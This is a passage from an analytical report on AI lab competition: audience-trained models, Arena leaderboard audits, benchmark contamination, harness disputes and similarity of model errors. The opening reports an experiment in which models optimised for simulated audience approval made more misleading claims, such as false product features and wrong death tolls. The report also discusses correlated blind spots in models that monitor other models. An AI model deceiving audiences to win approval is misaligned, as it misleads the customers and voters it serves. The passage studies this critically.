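To detect deception, GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source didn't support. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention silicone. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. Human reviewers agreed with 18 of 20 GPT-4o judgements on misleading claims in each setting.

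The table gives the results for text feedback, which usually improved win rates more.

| Setting | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
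| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary gives relative changes, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. For sales and elections, the summary also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another.

The strongest result is Qwen's on social media, where misleading posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. In sales, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance, and the model became barely more persuasive. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a model can gain popularity without deceiving its audience.

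Both models also wrote more populist campaign messages after training. El and Zou count this as misaligned behaviour because such messages often oversimplify issues and divide people. But populist messages can be truthful, so such messages are weaker evidence of deception.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they described people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biography, training still made the models more persuasive. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misleading sales pitches rose by 18% and populist messages by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell for the other three combinations of model and training method.

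El and Zou tested one case with real people, who responded much like the simulated customers. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The trained model was therefore more persuasive to real people too, though the test doesn't show whether false claims contributed.

These figures compare each model before and after training. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the training itself.

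El and Zou tested the effect of training a model on an audience's choices. They describe the experiment as one about competition, but no rival lab took part, and during training each message competed only with another draft by the same model. A lab that tunes a model for Arena's votes does something similar, but Arena's voters write their own questions and sometimes know the answers, while the simulated customers had no product description to check the pitches against. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false claims that simulated ones accept. Researchers who audited Arena have trained on votes from the site itself, which is closer to what a lab would do to climb a leaderboard.

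## Audits of AI leaderboards and how scores are inflated

Arena's votes come from real people, whereas El and Zou's models competed for simulated ones. The largest audit of the site began in November 2024, when researchers at Cohere, whose language models compete there, suspected unequal treatment and asked Arena why one of their models appeared in so few comparisons. During those discussions they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once.

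*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million comparisons and the records of 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere and so had a stake in the result, though others came from universities such as Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

### Private versions on Arena

To find unreleased models, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. In March, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, 27 models consistently named Meta. Google had ten private versions over the three months, the small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

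These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their developer. The three months also included Meta's launch, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was.

Arena published a score only for the version that a company released. A company could therefore test many versions and release the one with the highest score, and outsiders would not learn the other scores. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their data covers. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took first place a day later. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models in a week unless it is testing several at once.

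### The luckiest of many

A rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. If a lab submits 10 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rating on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 2 standard errors above.

The Elo formula gives a rough idea of what this means in points. For a model that is evenly matched with its opponents and has received *n* votes,

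$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{800}{\ln(10)\,\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Equally good versions tested | Best score above the true rating, in standard errors | In points, with 2,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 | 14 |

Twelve points is a very small difference in quality, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons. But the leading models in Arena's text table are so close together that 12 points could move a model about six places.

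In practice, a lab's versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is real. If true ratings vary between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points and each version has 2,000 votes, the best of 27 will score about 25 points above the average version. About 16 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and the rest is luck that new votes will remove.

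Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects scores by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. If those are the usual 95% margins, two identical models will typically land about 12 points apart. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Luck alone would not often produce a 38-point gap, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

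A simulation in the paper suggests much larger gains, but the figures given are inconsistent. In one place the gain is about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20. The gain depends on how much the versions' scores are assumed to vary. Gaining 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and gaining 50 from 20 requires about 27.

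### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena objected to the simulation because the researchers had chosen the variation themselves. It estimates that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, so Arena is probably right about how much a company gains by luck. Its estimate leaves out the lasting gain from finding the version that voters like best, which Arena considers a benefit to everyone.

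Arena also denied having a secret policy. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and let any developer submit as many versions as Arena's systems could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. These points weaken the charge of favouritism, though a rule open to everyone still helps the companies with the most versions to test.

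Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address the central problem, that companies can choose which score the public sees. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version it tests and to limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's preliminary plans included neither measure. Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired.

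Arena also announced a change to how new scores appear. Until then, a privately tested model could enter the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of the private test. Under the new rule, if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena would label the model's score "provisional" until the model received another 2,000 votes after its release.

A company that tests exactly 10 versions avoids the label, even though luck alone would raise the top score among 10 equally good versions by about 12 points. If Arena pools old and new votes, the 2,000 new ones cut that excess in half, and later votes shrink it further. The first votes still matter, because a model may hold first place for only a few days.

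### Visitors' questions as training data

Each comparison also shows a company what a visitor asked. Companies that run their models on their own servers see every question their models receive, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers can often obtain only a fifth of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%.

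Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the paper's final figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weights models brings it to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors want good answers, and large labs tend to have several of the best. Some of the inequality therefore comes from differences in model quality, but it still gives the leading labs more data to train on.

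That material is useful partly because some questions recur. Of the questions that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. The rest of the training data came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

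| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain that the paper's summary reports as 112%. As Arena pointed out, no human voted in this experiment, so it cannot show how much the same training would raise a model on the real leaderboard. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data, so a lab that already trains on a lot of ordinary conversation might gain much less.

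Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. MMLU is a poor test of that, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without learning any more facts. New questions from people who don't use Arena would be a better test. If the gains carried over, the training would have improved the model as well as its score.

Retiring models can distort the ranking even if no lab tries to raise its score, because the mix of questions changes and retired models aren't tested on the newer ones. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena publicly listed only 47 as retired. Russian questions, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

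In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B usually beat model D on the first kind and usually lost to it on the second. When D left before the second kind became common, B's early wins still counted and its final rank was too high. Because the win rates were invented, the simulation shows that this can happen but not how much it affects Arena.

### Submitting the same model twice

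A lab can benefit from luck without private tests by publicly entering several copies, or near-copies, of the same model and letting the highest-scoring one represent it. If 20 labs each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one lab enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 24, or about 21%.

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy of a model helps any lab with a realistic but uncertain chance of winning a ranking it cares about. The copy also changes the competition, which could raise or lower the original's rating, but this effect is small when there are many models and votes.

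A simulation estimated the gains by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generating artificial votes. A single copy moved some models up by about eight places on average in the tables for coding, expert questions and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models. Gains were much smaller in the main text table, which has more votes, and the top models gained little in any table because they had few places left to climb. The simulation shows how much a lab could gain, but it is not evidence that any lab has done this.

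Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each lab to rank its own models. Arena would then lower the score of any model that outscored one its lab had ranked higher. Suppose a lab enters a model and a copy, and ranks the model first. If the model scores 1500 and the copy 1510, the copy drops to 1500. If the model scores 1510 and the copy 1500, nothing changes. In both cases the lab's best score is the original model's score, so the lab gains nothing from the copy. In the simulations the benefit of copying almost disappeared, although a few models still gained up to about two places.

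The lab doesn't have to admit that two models are copies, and the organiser doesn't have to detect it. If labs order their models correctly, the extra information also makes the whole ranking more accurate. With moderate mistakes, the ranking is still more accurate than under the current method, but very poor orderings make it less accurate.

A lab might also deliberately give a false order. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weights model, but only the open one has a chance of leading its category. Ranking the closed model first would expose the open one to a penalty whenever the closed one scored low by chance. Applying the rule separately within each category removes this incentive. Letting labs revise their order over time would create a harder problem, because a lab could keep adding copies, watch how they score, and place each new one above the rest until one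 scored high by chance. The remedy also doesn't stop a lab from training its model to please Arena's voters.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, is the clearest case of tuning for voters. Its rise to second place on Arena in early April 2025 puzzled people who tried it, because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. Mark Zuckerberg's remark about the untuned release supports this explanation.

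Luck alone doesn't explain the episode, since Meta had made a separate version for conversation, and the version without that tuning ranked lower. The ranking was misleading because anyone who chose the model for its Arena rank would have received a different version. Tuning for conversation isn't wrong in itself, and many people want a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to.

The entry is also hard to reconcile with Arena's statement that it has always published results only for publicly available models. Singh and colleagues noted that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to match the one developers could use.

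### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Fixed tests don't rely on human votes, but a model may have seen the answers during training. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main coding benchmarks, contains 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model is given a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and writes a fix, which is then run against hidden tests to check whether it works. Both the problems and the original programmers' fixes are on the open internet, where labs collect training data.

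OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out what each model remembered about a problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number.

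A model can score higher from memory even when it doesn't recite the repair. In one problem from Django, a tool for building websites, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the option from Django's release notes. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best reported score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). But OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31, and it doesn't estimate how much leaked answers have raised any lab's score.

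The same audit found flaws that lower scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to other faults that the description left out. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading models may have been closer to the practical maximum than their scores suggested.

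OpenAI exposed real faults in the benchmark, but it was also competing in the ranking and may have had a commercial reason to abandon it. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that leaked answers can make rivals look better, especially open-weights models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% broken, while experienced engineers found 34.1%.

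A model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would therefore score between 66% and 73%, so the leading score of 80.3% must include at least 8 to 14 points from broken problems. Some of those passes may be good work, for instance where a model correctly guessed what an unclear description meant. Others may be incomplete repairs, because the engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's problems had weak tests that could accept them.

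A lab can also raise its score without leaked answers, by training on problems in the same format. Training for SWE-bench Verified could include thousands of other bugs from the same 12 Python projects. The model would get better at repairing those projects, which would help their maintainers, but its score would exaggerate how well it handles unfamiliar software. Chen and colleagues treat such training as pure waste in their game, but in practice some of it probably carries over to other software. Measuring how much would require new problems from projects that the lab had no reason to train on.

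### One model with two scores

The software that connects a model to a test can change the result more than the choice of model does. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, writes that when Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, the scores were much lower than those OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the gap to changes OpenAI made to the testing procedure, which were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

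The same dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. Its standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with it in July 2026. OpenAI objected that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest parts of long games. The company had trained the model to keep its reasoning and summarise long conversations, as ChatGPT does. In OpenAI's tests, changing these two settings tripled the scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

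By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both the standard and adapted setups. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the adapted setup, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one. The adapted runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each instead of $26,000 to $50,000, because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9% score near the top. ARC Prize had published both this score and the lower one on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the lower score was publicly available.

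*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in November also depended on the adapted setup. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. ARC Prize's main list has GPT-6.2 ahead, with 100% to Fable's 97.72%, so which of the two companies comes first depends on the setup.

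Both scores are accurate. The adapted score is closer to what a customer will get from a product that preserves the model's reasoning, while a researcher who wants to know how models perform under identical conditions needs the standard one. Comparisons mislead readers when they set one company's adapted score against another's standard score, or when a table doesn't show which setup each model used.

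### Rules, motives and safety

Most of these practices were within the rules, and some of them made models more useful.

| Practice | Status under the rules | Effect on the score if testers use new votes or questions |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the best of many private versions | Arena allows it | The part due to luck disappears |
| Entering a version that the public cannot use | Conflicts with Arena's stated policy | The released version may score lower |
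| Training on questions like those in the test | Usually allowed | Falls if the skill doesn't carry over |
| Learning test answers from public web pages | Often accidental, but it spoils the test | Falls on problems the model hasn't seen |
| Using a setup that preserves the model's reasoning | ARC Prize allows it and labels it | Stays high if the setup stays the same |

Deliberately training on secret answers or organising false votes would clearly be cheating. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can work out which anonymous model wrote an answer and vote for it cheaply, but they didn't look for such attacks themselves. Neither they nor OpenAI, in their separate audits, caught a lab cheating in either way.

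The evidence that labs chase scores is therefore strongest for Maverick. Singh and colleagues write of "apparent willful participation" by several leading labs, but their data can't establish that. They acknowledge that developers commonly finish a project with several candidate versions and have to choose one. Meta may have tested 27 versions to climb the leaderboard, to find out what users liked, or both. Leaked answers are even weaker evidence of motive, since a lab can collect them by accident along with public code. Evidence about intentions has to come from inside the companies, as in the reports about xAI's contractors and about Meta after the Llama 4 launch.

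None of the audits recorded how labs divided their money, computing power or staff, so none can show that safety work suffered. Some of the practices take little money or work. For example, a lab that already has 27 versions of a model can let Arena's visitors compare them without taking any of its safety team's time. Training a special version for voters takes more work, but the audits don't show who did that work or what they would otherwise have done.

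Faulty scores could also affect safety, because OpenAI uses coding evaluations in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides what safeguards a model needs. Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is, which might lead the company to take precautions it doesn't need. Tests that reject correct work, or a setup that discards the model's reasoning, can make a model look less capable than it is. Those errors are more dangerous, because a lab could release a model without safeguards against something the model can do.

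## Data on whether AI models and labs are becoming alike

Labs that compete on the same leaderboards might end up with similar models. Models can be similar in their overall performance, in their strengths and weaknesses, or in the answers they give and the mistakes they make. The leading models have clearly drawn closer in overall performance. Evidence on the other two kinds of similarity is mixed, and none of it shows that leaderboards are the cause.

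### Smaller gaps behind the leader

Raman and colleagues tested some of their theory's predictions on Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They averaged the results over eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the crowding near the top doesn't come only from a few companies releasing many models each.

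Gaps between ranks would narrow somewhat as more models enter, even if the spread in quality stayed the same. If ratings follow a bell curve and the number of models grows from 100 to 400, the expected gap between first and 10th shrinks by about 18%, and between first and 50th by about 27%. The gaps on Arena shrank by much more. This could still be partly because voters can no longer tell good answers apart, since Artificial Analysis found a wider gap between the best open-weights model and the leader when it switched to harder tests.

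Customers have also spread their business more widely. Raman and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. To measure the spread, they calculated the "effective number" of developers from each one's share *s* of the text processed:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of developers on OpenRouter is 4 when four developers have equal shares, and 1.9 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. This number grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers may be choosing different models for different jobs, or they may see so little difference between models that they switch for a lower price. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and it chooses the model automatically for some requests.

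### Strengths and weaknesses

To compare capability profiles, Raman and colleagues took each developer's highest-rated model and removed the effects of its overall quality and of each category's general level:

$$r = \text{rating} - \text{developer's average} - \text{category's average} + \text{overall average}$$

Suppose lab A scores 1500 in coding and 1460 in writing, while lab B scores 1440 in both. A's relative strength is +10 in coding and −10 in writing, and B's is −10 in coding and +10 in writing. B therefore counts as relatively strong in writing even though A scores higher there.

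The researchers then measured how similar these profiles were, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same pattern). The average across pairs of developers was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they shuffled the developers at random within each category. They concluded that there was little sign of one common profile.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Subtracting each category's average removes what the labs have in common, and the remaining strengths and weaknesses must sum to zero across labs. This keeps the average similarity slightly below zero almost regardless of how alike the labs are. A and B in the example above would come out as exact opposites even if their ratings differed by only a point or two.

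The size of the remaining differences is more informative, because it would be zero if every lab had the same profile. It grew at first and later shrank, both for the 14 developers present in every quarter and for the whole group. Profiles therefore seem to have become more alike recently, although more precise ratings could account for some of the decline.

Some specialisation has lasted. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category. If each quarter were a coin toss, the expected number of such combinations would be less than one, but the quarters are not independent because a developer's best model can stay the same for several of them. Some labs also have similar profiles. Google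 and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long exchanges and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong in following instructions and handling longer requests.

Labs also tend to improve more in categories where they trail their rivals. Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top model. For every 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by an additional 4.8 points. If the old model's rating was low by chance, its successor's improvement would look larger, but the researchers estimated from 116,257 Arena comparisons that this would account for only about 1 point in 10.

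The 4.8 figure comes from comparing each developer's lag in a category with its usual lag there. A developer can therefore catch up after an unusually bad result in creative writing and still trail in that category year after year.

Labs don't appear to improve more where their best rival is stronger, as they would if they simply imitated that rival's strengths. With a developer's own starting level held constant, a rival score 10 points higher was associated with a new model scoring 0.8 points lower, well within the margin of error of about 2.3 points. Labs seem to respond more to their own weaknesses than to a rival's strengths, though a small response to rivals is still possible.

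Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Competition and AI development changed together, and there is no comparable group of unranked labs.

### The same answers

Two models with the same ratings could still write very different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They took 100 requests based on real conversations and had each of 25 leading models answer every request 50 times. They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared these lists to measure how similar any two answers were, with identical answers scoring 1.

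For most pairs of models, the average similarity between their answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some wording matched exactly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers about time will share a subject and some vocabulary, however original they are. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

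Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

The metaphor of time as a river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues collected from 43 open-weights models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither Jiang's team nor Schaeffer's has a reliable figure for how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from people online but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

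Some of the similarity comes from default behavior that a lab or user can change. When the researchers asked for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery, or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### The same mistakes

Good models agree on most questions because they get them right, so their mistakes are a better test of likeness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. On the AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had chosen at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with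 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

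Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each get 80% of ten-option questions right. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree about 64% of the time. If they agree 75% of the time instead, κ, which measures agreement beyond that expected level, is about 0.3. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors.

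Both results suggest that errors will become more alike as models improve. But neither comes from tracking the same labs over time, so they don't show that rival labs' errors have become more alike.

A simpler explanation for shared errors is that some questions are hard for every model. If two models each miss 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of both, each is wrong 30% of the time overall. If their errors were unrelated across the whole test, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on about 15%, even though their errors are independent among questions of equal difficulty.

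Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for this with a standard method from educational testing. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and Kim and colleagues'.) The chance of a correct response is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a\theta + d)$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is higher for easier items, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and *Φ* turns the total into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for wrong answers that tempt everyone. With this adjustment, the excess similarity on HELM shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

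The adjustment can also hide real similarity. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the questions they miss look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated. Their similarity became visible as the researchers added other companies' models. HELM's models may therefore be fairly independent, or they may be so alike that the method cannot detect the similarity.

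The results are clearer in the Hugging Face data, where groups of similar models remained after the adjustment. These groups mostly matched who had built the models and which earlier models they came from. This is good evidence that related models make related mistakes, but weak evidence on whether rival labs are copying one another.

### Why models might be alike

Labs train on much of the same internet text, and a bias in that text can reach all of their models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) examines 12,000 answers from four language models about 300 writing systems. When one model wrongly credited scripts with a particular feature more often than expected, the other three usually did too. The average correlation between models on these errors was 0.91. Companies that train on similar text could produce this result without paying attention to one another's products.

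Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is a more direct route to similarity. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, citing The Information, reports that xAI did this with Anthropic's Claude for months. After Anthropic withdrew official access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to help build its models. TechRound quotes him as testifying, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies."

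A lagging company that distills a competitor's model is imitating it, but not necessarily from fear of standing out, since distillation would save time and money even if nobody published a ranking. Goel and colleagues tried to limit the effect of distillation by comparing only models from different developers, which excludes copying within a company but not between companies.

People who change jobs also take their methods with them. The Decoder reports that four leaders of xAI's coding work left within months, and such departures could make labs more alike if they joined rivals. None of the similarity studies tracks where researchers go, so the size of this effect is unknown.

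### Whether likeness is dangerous

Companies increasingly use one model to check another, but similar models are poor at checking each other. Suppose two models each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of dangerous outputs will get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will get past both, so the second model catches less than half of what the first one missed.

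Goel and colleagues found signs of this problem when nine models marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). In a separate experiment, large models trained on a smaller model's answers improved more when the two had made different mistakes.

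These experiments used ordinary test questions and language tasks. They did not test whether two similar models would also overlook the same sabotaged code or dangerous instructions, but it would be unwise to rely on a checker just because it comes from another company.

Similarity between labs may also make disasters less likely when a single failure is enough to cause one. Suppose four labs use four different methods, each with an independent 10% chance of being catastrophically unsafe. The chance that at least one method is unsafe is 34%, compared with 10% if all four labs use the same method.

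Shared methods also make safety research more useful. A technique for inspecting one model's internal workings is more likely to work on another with the same design, and labs can adopt each other's fixes with fewer changes.

This argument depends on which kind of failure is most worrying. With four different methods, the chance that all of them are unsafe is 0.01%, compared with 10% if the labs share one. Variety is therefore better if the world can survive one lab's failure and needs another lab to have a safe system. The example also assumes that the danger lies in the method. Labs with identical methods can still fail separately through careless testing or poor security, and then similarity gives much less protection. It would probably be safest for labs to share well-understood methods and check the results with very different models, but competition for rank gives them no particular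 reason to do this.

### Data that would reveal herding

A fund's holdings can reveal that it is a closet indexer. The nearest equivalent for an AI lab would be a dated record of how it divided computing power and staff among research projects. Researchers could use such records to start separating herding from the other explanations.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Common training text | Models share mistakes on subjects where their training text overlaps, and fewer where each lab has its own data |
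| Distillation | A model acquires a rival's unusual mistakes after training on its answers, and later versions lose them if access ends |
| Staff moves | Two labs' methods become more alike after researchers move between them |
| Learning from a rival's success | A lab adopts a method after seeing evidence that it works, and drops it if its own tests go badly |
| Herding to protect reputations | A lab copies a rival although its own tests favour something else, especially when a failure could cost its leaders their jobs or funding |

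The hardest cases to tell apart are a lab that was persuaded and a lab that ignored its own evidence. Only internal test results and the reasons managers gave at the time would show which had happened.

Researchers could run some weaker tests with public data. For example, they could check whether labs' next models improve most in the categories that gained weight in Artificial Analysis' October 2026 leaderboard redesign. This would show whether labs respond to the leaderboard, but not whether they fear being different.

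Labs in the middle of the leaderboards should, in theory, imitate the most, so if herding explained the models' similar errors, mid-ranked models would be the most alike. In Goel and colleagues' data, the most accurate models were the most alike. This is weak evidence against herding as the main cause, because a model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how secure its developers feel.

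## How investors, the press and employers reward rank

Labs have a reason to chase rank only if somebody rewards it. Investors could do so by paying more for a lab's shares, customers by buying more from it, and employers by promoting or dismissing the people who built a model. Some of the evidence measures an effect by comparing prices or sales around an event. Other evidence documents a practice through companies' statements or internal papers, and the rest is anecdotes about single people or firms. The measured effects are mostly those of a model's quality or release timing, rather than of a lab moving up one place in a ranking.

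### Share prices

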